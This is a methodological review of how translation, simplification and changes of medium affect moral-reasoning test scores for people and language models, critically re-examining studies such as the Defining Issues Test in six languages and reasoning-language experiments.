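Professional translation does not guarantee that scores are comparable across languages. For *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse*, Lee, Lehmann and colleagues (2023) asked 524 health professionals in California, urban France and urban China to rate six statements such as "People who use alcohol or other drugs are immoral". Professional translators prepared and proofread the French and Chinese versions. The six statements measured a single construct in each country, but the model fitted clearly worse when it assumed equal loadings across countries, with its fit index falling from 0.991 to 0.949 out of a maximum of 1.

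Lee and colleagues nevertheless compared the average scores and found that the Chinese professionals moralised drug use more than the other two groups. Comparing averages requires equal loadings and intercepts across the groups, so the data do not support that conclusion. The Chinese professionals may be more judgmental, or some of the statements may sound less harsh in Chinese. The researchers also recruited the groups differently, reaching the Californians by email, telephone and social media and approaching many of the Chinese participants in hospitals.

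Some problems with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire are harder to attribute to translation. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) gave the Dutch version of the questionnaire's 20-item short form to 1,496 students in Ghent. They could not fit the five-foundation model because the answers about fairness and sanctity were too closely related. A model with three broader factors scored only 0.72 on a fit index where they considered values above 0.95 good. Reliability was also low, with Cronbach's alphas between 0.41 and 0.53 for the five foundations.

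De Buck and Pauwels then tested whether the three-factor model worked the same way for men and women. A significance test rejected equal loadings, but requiring the loadings to be equal raised the fit index slightly, from 0.702 to 0.720. Neither result means much when the model fits this badly. They did not compare the Dutch version with the English one, so their study doesn't show that translation caused the poor fit.

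Two other findings suggest that the questionnaire itself is at fault. The same students also completed a Dutch version of the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, which asks how much money they would want for acts such as kicking a dog in the head. The five-foundation model fitted their answers on that scale fairly well, at 0.94, so Dutch speakers can give answers that fit the theory. The questionnaire also had reliability problems before anyone translated it into Dutch. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) cites alphas as low as 0.24 for loyalty.

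Larger comparisons disagree about whether the five foundations hold across cultures. De Buck and Pauwels cite a study by Iurino and Saucier that failed to reproduce them with the short form across 27 countries, and one by Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz that found a stable five-factor structure in both Western and non-Western samples. Until researchers resolve this conflict, a difference between a model's fairness scores in two languages is weak evidence that its values differ between them.

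The questionnaire's makers have since revised it as the MFQ-2, which has 36 items and splits fairness into equality (the same treatment for everyone) and proportionality (rewards according to merit). The MFQ-2's first validation study had more than 3,900 participants in 19 populations. Musa and colleagues describe its reliability and cross-cultural validity as strong, but also cite evidence that loyalty may split into loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's country. If it splits in one language but not another, a single loyalty score would not mean the same thing in both.

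In March 2026, before collecting any data, Musa and colleagues published a plan for validating a German version. They intend to report results for all 36 items even if the fit is poor, which keeps German scores comparable in form with scores from elsewhere. They will recruit only people who were born and live in Germany, so testing whether the German items work like the English ones would also require data from English speakers.

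### The Defining Issues Test in six languages

Psychologists can check a translated questionnaire by looking at how many people's answers vary together. Most studies of language models test too few models for that and compare scores directly. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues gave the Defining Issues Test to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat 70B in English and five other languages. They translated the nine stories with Google Translate, and native speakers who checked the translations suggested changing only a word or two per story. The table shows the post-conventional scores, which measure how highly a model ranks considerations of rights and principle.

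| | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Swahili | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.68 | 54.12 | 53.27 | 49.44 | 47.43 | 42.39 |
| ChatGPT | 48.09 | 51.18 | 42.27 | 45.26 | 39.12 | 25.63 |
| Llama 2 | 48.90 | 40.72 | 40.62 | 36.24 | 30.25 | – |

Khandelwal and colleagues link the low scores in Swahili and Hindi to how little training data exists in those languages. Poor command of the language is a good explanation for some of the results. Llama 2 often replied in English to Swahili prompts, and its Swahili score is close to the 30.56 that random rankings give on these stories.

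ChatGPT's reported average of 25.63 in Hindi understates its performance. The paper gives no result for one of the nine stories, and the average is 25.63 only if that story is counted as zero. Over the other eight stories the average is 28.8, which is still no better than guessing.

GPT-4's losses are harder to attribute to poor language skills, because they vary by story. Five of the nine stories come from the Defining Issues Test, including Kohlberg's well-known case of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. The other four, including Timmy's, first appeared in 2023. Scores are published for each story, so the two groups can be compared separately.

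| GPT-4's change from English | All nine stories | Five older stories | Four newer stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −1.6 | −5.8 | +3.8 |
| Russian | −2.4 | −7.4 | +3.8 |
| Chinese | −6.2 | −11.5 | +0.3 |
| Swahili | −8.3 | −12.7 | −2.7 |
| Hindi | −13.3 | −20.4 | −4.4 |

In Chinese, the model's whole loss comes from the older stories, whereas ChatGPT and Llama 2 lost more on the newer stories (5.8 and 19.8 points) than on the older ones (0.5 and 6.9). All three models received the same text, so if Google had translated the older stories badly, ChatGPT and Llama 2 should have lost more on those too.

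GPT-4 may have learned about the older stories, or even their scoring, from English texts in its training data. Its English score would then partly reflect recall, and the gap between languages would partly reflect how much less it had read about the test in Chinese or Hindi. This is only a guess because each group has so few stories, but testing newly written stories in every language would be an easy way to check it.

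GPT-4 scored almost as high in Russian as in English, yet its verdicts on the stories in Russian disagreed most with those in other languages. This would happen if the model understood Russian well but applied different norms in it. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the verdicts reflect the values of Russian speakers, who are far from English speakers on a map of national values drawn from survey data. But Russia is close to China on the same map, and the models' verdicts in Russian and Chinese differed considerably.

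The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 later scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). The 6-point gap is about the same as GPT-4's, but both scores are some 20 points lower than GPT-4's. If random guessing would score about the same on these stories as on Khandelwal and colleagues' nine, the Chinese score is at the level of guessing and the English one is only slightly above it. A gap between two scores that low is weak evidence of how the model's moral reasoning differs between languages.

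### Story language and reasoning language

When researchers translate a test, they usually change both the language of the dilemma and the language the model reasons in. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) changed them separately. They gave models English and Chinese versions of each story and instructed them to reason in English or in Chinese, which makes four combinations.

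Like Costa and colleagues' second experiment, the design crosses two factors that usually change together. It addresses a question that earlier multilingual tests left open. One of these tests was MultiTP, a set of trolley problems by Jin and colleagues (2025). Li and colleagues cite it for its finding that models' agreement with people shifts systematically between languages.

Li and colleagues used 847 quarrels from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" and 1,048 stories from the Chinese benchmark CMoralEval, which they rewrote to match the forum's style. The models answered only whether the narrator was at fault. Of the thirteen models, nine completed all four combinations: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 235B, Ernie 4.5 21B, GLM-4.6, Grok 4, Magistral Medium, Nemotron Nano 9B and GPT-OSS-20B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese when told to, and Kimi K2 and Llama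 4 Maverick produce no separate reasoning text.

The results for Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, show how the calculation works. The table gives the share of Reddit narrators the model blamed.

| | Reasoned in English | Reasoned in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 46.3% | 29.9% |
| Chinese story | 46.5% | 38.5% |

Changing the reasoning language from English to Chinese lowered the share by 16.4 points for English stories and 8.0 points for Chinese ones, an average effect of 12.2 points. Changing the story's language from English to Chinese raised the share by 0.2 points when the model reasoned in English and 8.6 points when it reasoned in Chinese, an average effect of 4.4 points.

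Magistral blamed the narrators slightly more often when it read the stories in Chinese, and became more lenient only when it also reasoned in Chinese. An ordinary translated test would have compared only the all-English and all-Chinese conditions, in which Magistral blamed the narrators 46.3 and 38.5 percent of the time. This 7.8-point drop combines a 4.4-point increase from reading in Chinese with a 12.2-point decrease from reasoning in Chinese. A researcher who saw only the overall drop might wrongly conclude that Magistral finds the Chinese versions of the stories less blameworthy.

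Li and colleagues averaged the absolute sizes of these effects over the nine models. On the Reddit stories, the reasoning language shifted the share of blamed narrators by 7.2 points and the story language by 3.5. On the Chinese stories, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3. They conclude that the reasoning language matters about twice as much as the story language.

The published results for individual models average to different figures, 11.3 and 7.2 points for the Reddit stories and 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese ones. Some of the entries must be wrong. Grok 4 appears to blame 34.4 percent of narrators when it reads and reasons in English and 53.6 percent when it reasons in Chinese. At least 19 percent of its verdicts would have to change to produce that difference, but the paper reports elsewhere that only 12 percent did. The reasoning language has the larger average effect in both sets of figures,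 but the ratio of two to one is uncertain.

The average also depends heavily on models that followed the instruction less often. Six of the nine models reasoned in English at least 94 percent of the time when told to do so for a Chinese story. For these six, the effects were 5.2 points for the reasoning language and 3.5 for the story language. For the less compliant models, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 and Ernie, the effects were 10.7 and 3.1 points.

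Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, is the most extreme case. On the stories from the Chinese benchmark, it never followed the instruction to reason in English. Yet it blamed 43.6 percent of the narrators in the Chinese versions when told to reason in English and 31.5 percent when told to reason in Chinese. If it reasoned in Chinese both times, the language of its reasoning cannot explain the 12-point gap.

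### A change of language or a change of role

The wording of the instruction may explain Ernie's result. Li and colleagues told each model that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese who thinks only in that language. A model could treat the Chinese version as a request to play a Chinese person and give the verdict it associates with that role. The instruction would then change the norms the model applies, whatever language it reasons in.

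Some of the explanations read this way. In one Reddit story, the narrator and their partner had taken in the narrator's sister and her husband, who had lost their home to their child's medical bills. The narrator asked the guests to stop showering together. In the all-English condition, a model blamed the narrator for imposing a needless restriction on people under great stress. In the all-Chinese condition, it sided with the narrator, saying that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese families. Nothing in the story places these people in China. Li and colleagues chose this case for its striking change of verdict, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

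They tested the role-playing explanation on 30 stories with three models. An alternative instruction told the model to answer in Chinese but keep exactly the moral standards it would use in English. Under the usual Chinese instruction, 50 percent of Ernie's verdicts differed from its English ones, compared with 37 percent under the alternative. Qwen's rate fell from 28.6 to 25.0 percent and Claude's from 11.5 to 7.7 percent.

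Li and colleagues describe these as reductions of 12 to 33 percent and infer that role-playing is only part of the explanation. With so few stories, the drops for Qwen and Claude probably amount to one verdict each. The experiment also kept the answers in Chinese, so it does not isolate the effect of the role. To test that directly, researchers could tell the model that it is a native Chinese speaker and ask it to reason in English.

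Poor proficiency in Chinese is unlikely to explain the shifts, because the reasoning language had some of its largest effects on Ernie and DeepSeek-R1, which Chinese companies developed. The models' Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning, but this is weak evidence that they thought less carefully in Chinese, since expressing the same content takes far fewer characters in Chinese.

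The models' moral priorities seemed to stay much the same when the language changed. Li and colleagues had five of the thirteen models rate how strongly each story involved care, loyalty, authority and other moral foundations, then estimated how much each foundation affected the verdicts. The order of importance was similar across the four conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The overall tendency to blame changed most between reasoning languages.

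In the measurement model, this looks more like a shift in the intercept than a change in the loadings. Such a shift would make the share of blamed narrators incomparable between languages, although a model that blames people more for causing harm when tested in English would probably do so in Chinese too. The result depends on the rating models, which agreed poorly with two human raters on several foundations in a small sample of difficult stories.

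### How much the translation matters

DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit stories into Chinese, and Qwen3 235B translated the Chinese stories into English. Both models were instructed to produce natural, colloquial text with cultural adaptation where appropriate, so some details of the stories changed along with the language. In one post, a narrator who had been watching YouTube clips about a meat smoker became a user of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and a text message became a link on WeChat.

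A reader of that version would reasonably assume that the quarrel takes place in China and judge it by Chinese expectations. If the verdict changes, the setting could be the reason. Test makers could reduce this problem by stating in both versions where the story happens.

Other adaptations affected how people came across. An English post said the narrator's sister-in-law lived at home while her mother paid many of her bills. In the Chinese version she was "lying flat" at home, slang for giving up on work and ambition, which makes her sound lazy.

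Li and colleagues checked the translations in several ways. Two bilingual team members read a random sample and confirmed that the content and moral framing were intact. Language models rated the moral content of the stories similarly in both languages, with correlations of 0.89 for the Reddit stories and 0.83 for the Chinese ones. A measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.71 and 0.79 for the two sets. Li and colleagues warn that good translations can score low on this measure, and "frenemy" and its Chinese counterpart, "plastic sister", scored only 0.43. These checks make gross errors unlikely, but a correlation across hundreds of stories would hardly change if translation had added a loaded phrase such as "lying flat" to a few dozen of them.

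The best check was to repeat the Reddit experiment with Google Translate, using the eight models that could complete it. The average effects were 7.8 points for the reasoning language and 3.4 for the story language, close to the original figures. This is good evidence that the larger effect of the reasoning language was not due to the choice of translator.

The repetition also shows that this average depends on a few models. The reasoning language clearly mattered more than the story language only for DeepSeek-R1, Nemotron and Ernie. The two effects were nearly equal for Qwen, GLM, Grok and GPT-OSS, and the story language mattered slightly more for Claude. Without Ernie, whose reasoning effect was 27.9 points, the averages fall to 4.9 and 2.9.

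The gap between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions changed more. Models blamed narrators 5.6 points less often in the all-Chinese condition with the original translations, and 2.6 points less often with Google's. Li and colleagues describe the two results as close, and the difference between them could be chance. But if the second figure is more accurate, more than half of the apparent leniency in Chinese came from how DeepSeek-R1 had adapted the stories. A researcher who compared only the all-English and all-Chinese scores from one translation could not have detected this.

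### Many changed verdicts behind a small change in the average

The finding that the reasoning language matters twice as much applies to averages, not to individual verdicts. On the Reddit stories, changing only the story's language altered 18.3 percent of verdicts, averaged over the nine models, and changing only the reasoning language altered 17.8 percent. On the Chinese stories, the figures were 16.1 and 13.1 percent.

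The averages moved less when the story's language changed because the changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Changes caused by the reasoning language were more one-sided. In a sample of about 13,000 pairs of answers to the Reddit stories, 68 percent of the changed verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them when the model reasoned in Chinese. The reasoning language therefore matters most for comparing rates of blame between languages, but the story's language matters just as much for whether a Chinese user would get the same answer as an English one about a particular quarrel.

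Part of the 18.3 percent may come from rewording rather than from the switch to Chinese. A translation replaces every word of a story, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that even small edits within English changed 7.5 percent of verdicts. Li and colleagues ran each prompt once at a temperature of zero, which keeps random variation low, but verdicts that were close to a tie could still change. They did not test stories that were reworded but kept in English. One way to do so would be to translate each story into Chinese and back, have a bilingual reader correct any changed facts, and give the result to the same models. If that version changed 15 percent of verdicts, most of the apparent effect of language would be an effect of rewording.

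## Simplifying the dilemma or adding detail

Researchers simplify moral tests for people who would struggle with the original text, such as children or adults with intellectual disabilities. Reading skill can distort scores on written dilemmas, as *Visual Encoding of Social Cues Contributes to Moral Reasoning* points out in support of a test that uses pictures. Plainer language should remove that difficulty without changing the moral problem, but shortening a story requires deciding which details matter. Many moral tests are supposed to measure whether the respondent can decide that.

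Educational testing distinguishes accommodations, which change how a person takes a test but not what it measures, from modifications, which change what it measures. Reading the questions aloud is an accommodation in a mathematics exam because the exam isn't meant to test reading. In a reading comprehension test, the same help is a modification because the pupil no longer has to read. Classifying a change therefore requires first deciding what the test should measure.

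### One dilemma simplified in two ways

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave language models a story about Julian, who is at a seafood restaurant for his grandmother's 80th birthday. The week before, he finished a book about octopus intelligence. His grandmother serves him grilled octopus, her favourite dish, while the family waits to toast. The table shows parts of the original story next to two possible simplifications.

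| Original | Plain language | Cut down |
|---|---|---|
| The book "detailed octopuses' problem-solving abilities, emotional responses, and complex nervous systems" | The book said that octopuses solve problems, have feelings and have complex nerves | Octopuses can suffer |
| "His grandmother, beaming with pride, served him first" | His grandmother smiled proudly and gave him the first piece | Julian will hurt his grandmother if he refuses |
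| "white tablecloth and flickering candles" | The table had a white cloth and candles | (left out) |
| "What should Julian do in this situation?" | What should Julian do? | Should Julian eat the octopus or refuse it? |

A respondent who reads the plain-language version still has to notice that the book is relevant to the meal. The cut-down version states that octopuses suffer, which the book only suggests. It also says how the grandmother will react and leaves only two options, so a respondent can no longer propose that Julian eat the octopus this once and talk to her later.

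The shortened version might still be usable for testing how people weigh an animal's suffering against a relative's feelings, but it gives away the answer if the test is whether they notice the problem. Even the candles matter in that second test, because part of the task is telling irrelevant details like them from relevant ones like the book.

### A shorter Defining Issues Test

The behavioural DIT (bDIT) replaces the rating and ranking of twelve statements with eight multiple-choice questions on each of three stories. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* describes each question as offering three considerations, one based on personal interest, one based on existing norms and one that is post-conventional. Someone who picks the post-conventional option in 12 of the 24 questions has a P-score of 50, while picking at random gives 33 on average.

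Choi, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring moral reasoning using moral dilemmas*, gave the bDIT and a three-story form of the original to 353 American college students. The 108 who took the bDIT in a laboratory finished in 6.5 minutes on average. Earlier work reported that the original takes at least 20 minutes, but Choi and colleagues did not time it themselves.

The two P-scores had a correlation of 0.71. Random error in either test lowers a correlation, so Choi and colleagues estimated what it would be without error by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

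0.71 / √(reliability of bDIT × reliability of DIT) = 0.87

The product of the two reliabilities must therefore be about 0.67, for example if each were about 0.82. Even with a correlation of 0.87, about a quarter of the variance in one score is unrelated to the other.

A correlation also does not measure whether the two tests give scores at the same level. The result therefore supports using the bDIT to compare respondents with one another, but not to compare a bDIT score with published averages for the original test.

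Choi and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning, meaning questions that work differently for men and women. The psychologist Carol Gilligan had argued that tests based on Kohlberg's theory undervalue care, a consideration that women often endorse. Neither of two statistical methods found such a question. With only 81 men and a strict threshold to allow for the many comparisons, the methods could have missed small differences. Han (2023) later tested more than 1,400 people and found no significant differences by gender, politics or religion (*Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test across different genders*).

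These analyses compare groups of people who all took the short version, so they cannot show whether shortening the test changed what it measures. Comparing the two versions item by item would be difficult, because people choose among three considerations in the short version but rank twelve in the original.

*To kill or not to kill*, a systematic review, suggests that the DIT and its revised versions, including the bDIT, could become the gold standard for measuring moral decision-making. However, the University of Alabama's *Behavioral DIT (bDIT)* guidance warns that the bDIT cannot completely replace the original and recommends it only when the original is impossible or very difficult to give.

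### Moral questions for men with intellectual disabilities

The Sociomoral Reflection Measure–Short Form (SRM-SF) consists of eleven brief questions without stories, such as how important it is to keep a promise to a friend. The respondent answers "very important", "important" or "not important" and then explains why. A trained scorer assigns each explanation to one of four stages, which run from obeying authority and avoiding punishment at Stage 1 to rights, values and character in society at Stage 4. The average stage is multiplied by 100 to give a score between 100 and 400. The psychologist John Gibbs, who revised Kohlberg's theory, left out the post-conventional stages because few people in any culture reach them.

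Langdon, Murphy and colleagues (2010), in *The psychometric properties of the Socio-Moral Reflection Measure*, recruited 32 men with intellectual disabilities (average IQ 59) and 28 men without (average IQ 102). An interviewer asked the men with disabilities the questions and wrote down their answers, so they did not have to read or write.

All the men also took the Moral Theme Inventory, in which they listened to two recorded children's stories and picked out other stories and messages with the same moral theme. Langdon and colleagues expected it to work better than the SRM-SF for the men with disabilities, since recognising a good answer seems easier than producing one. The table shows Cronbach's alpha for the SRM-SF and, for both tests, the agreement between scores taken two weeks apart.

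| | Men with disabilities | Men without | Both groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRM-SF, alpha at first session | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| SRM-SF, two-week agreement | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Moral Theme Inventory, two-week agreement | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Contrary to the prediction, the SRM-SF was about as reliable for the men with disabilities as for the others, but their scores on the Moral Theme Inventory were very unstable. The recordings removed the need to read, but these men still did worse on comprehension questions about the stories. Poor comprehension may have made their moral answers less stable.

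The last column is misleading because its measure of agreement rises when respondents differ more from one another, and the two groups had very different average scores. Combining the groups raised the figure for the Moral Theme Inventory to 0.81 without making anyone's answers more consistent.

The main evidence for validity has the same weakness. The two tests correlated at 0.73 and 0.83 in the two sessions, but Langdon and colleagues calculated these correlations across all the men together. If one group does worse on both tests, the tests will correlate even if one of them measures only vocabulary.

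Language ability still affected SRM-SF scores, which had a correlation of 0.53 with a test of spoken language among the men with disabilities. These men averaged Stage 2 and the other men averaged Stage 3. Langdon and colleagues report that intelligence accounted for many of the differences between the groups, but not for the gap in overall scores. Their adjustment for intelligence is fragile because all the men in one group had IQs below 70 and all those in the other had IQs above 70, so it compares the groups at a level of intelligence they do not share.

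A test that asks for explanations also excludes people who say little. Thomason, Gudjonsson and colleagues (2014), in *Sociomoral Reasoning in Adults with ADHD*, could not score 4 of 43 adults, some of whom gave answers such as "because it is important". In Hodge, Taylor and McAlaney's *Is It Still Double Edged?* (2020), 14 of 135 students gave no scorable response. If these people also reason differently, excluding them distorts the average, just as dropping refusals can distort a model's score.

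Removing the stories also changed the task. The question about promises names the value at stake, and nothing in it conflicts with keeping the promise. The SRM-SF can therefore measure how someone justifies a value, but not whether they would recognise it in a complicated situation or what they would give up for it.

### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

Kilov and colleagues call the moral features of a story "pre-highlighted" when the writer has already picked them out. Benchmark writers usually keep only the details that plainly matter, describe them with loaded verbs such as "steal", and end with an explicit choice. Readers also assume that anything a brief story mentions is there for a reason.

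To test whether this help inflates models' results, Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. The first used twelve published stories. In one, a technology reviewer called Emma receives a product from a company and finds it "subpar and potentially harmful to users". She must decide whether to criticise it publicly, which could damage the company's reputation, or stay silent to protect her relationship with the company.

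The second experiment used twelve unpublished stories with many irrelevant details. In one, Ethan visits a family to see whether they could take in a rescued cat. The day is warm, dogs are barking, and boxes and bags cover the floors. The three children are thin, wear clothes with holes in them, and try to hug him. Ethan rejects the home, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The story never mentions neglect, and the only question is what else Ethan should do.

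For each story, respondents listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, and explained why each mattered. They then recommended an action and said what further information would help. In each experiment, 22 members of the public did the same tasks, and Kilov and colleagues kept the best human answer to each story. The second experiment also included the best answers from professional philosophers. Almost 600 other people per experiment then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each task.

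A Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a strength for each respondent. If two respondents have strengths a and b, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The public's strength is set at 0. GPT-4o's strength at identifying features in the published stories was 0.33, so raters would prefer its answer to the public's 58 percent of the time. The next table converts the other statistically significant results for this task in the same way.

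| Model | Preferred to the public, published stories | Preferred to the public, new stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

On the new stories, Claude and DeepSeek went from doing better than the public to doing worse, and GPT-4o and o1 no longer did better. Claude and Gemini also did worse than the public at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching conclusions, and Gemini did better at asking for further information. The philosophers did no better than the public on any task.

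Kilov and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning. Their argument is stronger for benchmarks that claim to measure moral competence broadly than for those that claim only to measure how models weigh stated considerations, since the latter can reasonably state them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar view from Haas and colleagues, who say that a competent judge must also handle morally irrelevant considerations.

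### Other explanations for the drop

The two experiments used different stories, not two versions of the same ones, so irrelevant detail is only one possible cause of the drop. The published stories included Kohlberg's case of Heinz and the stolen drug, which was probably in the models' training data, and familiarity could have raised their results in the first experiment. The raters also lived in different places, with 69 percent of the first group in the United States or Canada and 73 percent of the second in the United Kingdom.

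The human answers could also be the cause, because every strength in the table is relative to them. Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer. A model that did "worse than the public" therefore did worse than a selected answer, not an average one. If the selected answers were better in the second experiment, every model would have seemed to decline.

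The models lost some of their lead on all five tasks, as this explanation predicts. But Kilov and colleagues note that a poor list of features also weakens the answers that build on it, so a general decline fits their explanation too.

The raters also agreed less than the published figure suggests. On average, 72 to 73 percent of them sided with the majority on each comparison. But a majority is always at least half, and eight raters choosing at random would average 64 percent. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that raters may also have responded to style.

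The comparison between the new stories and the published ones was also imperfect. GPT-4o, one of the models in the experiment, had rewritten the new stories to remove morally loaded language. Some still highlighted the moral problem. In one, an engineer called Marcus learns that governments could use the technology he would develop "to track political dissidents". Kilov and colleagues republished the study in 2026 with the same six models, so it provides no evidence about newer ones.

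### Testing plain language on models

None of these experiments gave a language model the same dilemma in both ordinary and plain language. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva deleted or added single sentences in Reddit posts and recorded whether the verdicts changed, but not whether the models identified the details that mattered.

A direct test would need several dozen unpublished stories, each in four versions. Each story would appear in both ordinary and plain language, with the moral problem either stated or left for the respondent to find. All four versions would contain the same irrelevant details, so that length and clutter did not change with the wording. A person would check every version against a list of the facts. The researchers would run each version several times on the same models and score the answers without knowing which version each came from.

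The models should answer factual questions, such as how many children Ethan met, before the moral one. If a model understands both wordings equally well but gives different moral answers, poor reading is unlikely to be the cause. Human respondents should answer the same versions. An accommodation should help weak readers much more than strong ones, so if strong readers also change their moral answers, the rewriting has probably altered the dilemma.

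Suppose a model reading Ethan's story raised the possibility of neglect in half its answers to the ordinary version, half its answers to the plain version, and nearly all its answers to a version that mentioned neglect. For that model, the plain wording would be an accommodation and mentioning neglect would be a modification. If the plain wording alone raised the share to nearly all, the researchers would need to check whether it had made the text easier to understand or drawn attention to the thin children.

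## Presenting the dilemma in pictures, speech or simulation

Drawing a dilemma adds details that the written version leaves out. The written footbridge case describes the man on the bridge only as large. An illustrator has to give him an age, a skin colour, clothes and an expression, and decide how far below him the five workers stand and whether their faces show. Some of these details could easily change a verdict. Age, for example, had one of the strongest effects on people's choices in the Moral Machine.

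Pictures also leave out facts that a sentence can state. The written case specifies that the man's body will stop the trolley, but a drawing of a man on a bridge cannot establish this. A viewer may therefore refuse to push him because they doubt his body would stop the trolley, whatever they think about killing one person to save five.

The medium can affect results even in comparisons that were not designed to study it. Moral Machine players saw drawings of the two outcomes, while the language models that Takemoto compared with them received written descriptions. This difference may account for some of the gap he measured between people and models.

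### What a picture can contribute

A picture can show only the words of a dilemma, as a screenshot does, illustrate a text that is complete without it, or add a fact that decides the case. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the last kind, in which someone who feels overheated accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. This sounds risky from the words alone, but the picture shows a concerned adult in a public place in daylight, and people rated the action as neutral.

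The table applies the distinction to the switch case.

| Version of the switch case | What the picture adds | What a changed verdict could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of the written case | Typeface and layout | The respondent misread the words or reacted to the format |
| Written case beside a drawing of the tracks | Ages, faces, distances | The respondent reacted to the added details or paid less attention to the words |
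| "Should you pull the lever?" beside a drawing that alone shows who is on each track | The number of people at risk | The respondent saw a fact that the words do not give |

Only the screenshot should leave every verdict unchanged. If only the drawing shows who is on each track, removing it makes the dilemma different and much vaguer, and a respondent who gives the same answer with and without the drawing may have ignored it.

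### Pushing a man in virtual reality

The largest reported effects of medium on people come from studies using virtual reality headsets. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) gave some participants the written footbridge case and put others on a virtual bridge with a large man in front of them. A voice told the second group that a train was coming, and then that they could save the people on the track by pushing the man. They had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing, while the people on the track shouted for help.

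| | Written case: pushing is acceptable | Written case: "I would do it" | Virtual reality: pushed the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, 40 students | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Study 2, 60 members of the public | 10% | 10% | 63.3% |

The two groups differed in task as well as medium. The readers judged an act or predicted their own behaviour, while the people in the headset had to act. Nobody watched the virtual scene and then judged whether pushing was acceptable, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 53-point gap in Study 2 comes from the medium.

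Other differences between the groups could have contributed. Before the dilemma, the virtual-reality group did a practice task that required pushing an object, which may have made pushing seem the expected response. Francis and colleagues tested whether the joystick itself encouraged pushing by having another 40 students answer written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard. The device made no significant difference.

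In Study 2, the virtual-reality group had also scored higher beforehand on a questionnaire about selfish and callous traits (37.1 against 30.6). This is unlikely to explain the gap, because the gap was just as large in Study 1, where both groups averaged 28.7.

Participants' heart rates rose by five to six beats per minute in the virtual dilemma and by less than two among the readers. More people pushed in the virtual dilemma, although one influential theory holds that emotion makes people refuse to harm others directly, which implies that fewer should push when the scene is more upsetting. Changes in heart rate did not predict who pushed. Francis and colleagues suggest that seeing the five people made letting them die feel worse than pushing the man.

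### Smaller effects in other simulations

Later experiments mostly found smaller gaps. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviewed 29 papers and found a general trend towards sacrificing one person to save several. The table shows five experiments from the review that compared virtual reality with text.

| Dilemma | Participants | Accepted the sacrifice, text | Accepted the sacrifice, virtual reality |
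|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 82 | 18% | 53% |
| Footbridge | 107 | 31% | 43% |
| Footbridge | 40 | 41% | 54% |
| Switch | 40 | 76% | 95% |
| Switch | 60 | 77% | 82% |

All five differences go in the same direction, but some are too small to rule out chance. If the groups were about equal in size, the gap is about 1.3 standard errors among the 107 participants and about half a standard error among the 60. The share of readers who accepted pushing the man in the written case also varied across experiments, from 18 to 41 percent.

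Two studies of driving dilemmas, with 85 and 93 participants, found little difference between using a headset and an ordinary screen, or between seeing a realistic scene and a text-based one. A driver chooses whom to hit but never has to push anyone, so this result may not carry over to the footbridge case. It is still evidence against the idea that simulation always makes people more willing to sacrifice one person for several.

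Simulations can also introduce perception and steering errors. In another driving experiment in the review, 32 people had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When the choice was between hitting five pedestrians and hitting nobody, only 62.5 percent avoided the five. No moral view recommends hitting five people for no reason, so the rest must have failed to see the pedestrians or to steer in time. When the choice was between five pedestrians and one, 43 percent spared the five. It would be a mistake to score all the others as putting rules before outcomes, because some may have reacted too slowly.

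Test makers can design a test for pictures from the start instead of converting a written one. *Visual Encoding of Social Cues Contributes to Moral Reasoning* uses the So-Moral task, which shows everyday social conflicts in photographs taken from the viewpoint of someone involved. Respondents decide what they would do and explain why, and a scorer rates how mature the explanation is. Respondents have to read faces and gestures, so a written version that described a classmate as hurt would tell them part of what they are meant to work out. So-Moral scores need their own evidence of validity, even though they don't have to match scores on a written test.

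### The same dilemmas as text, caption and image

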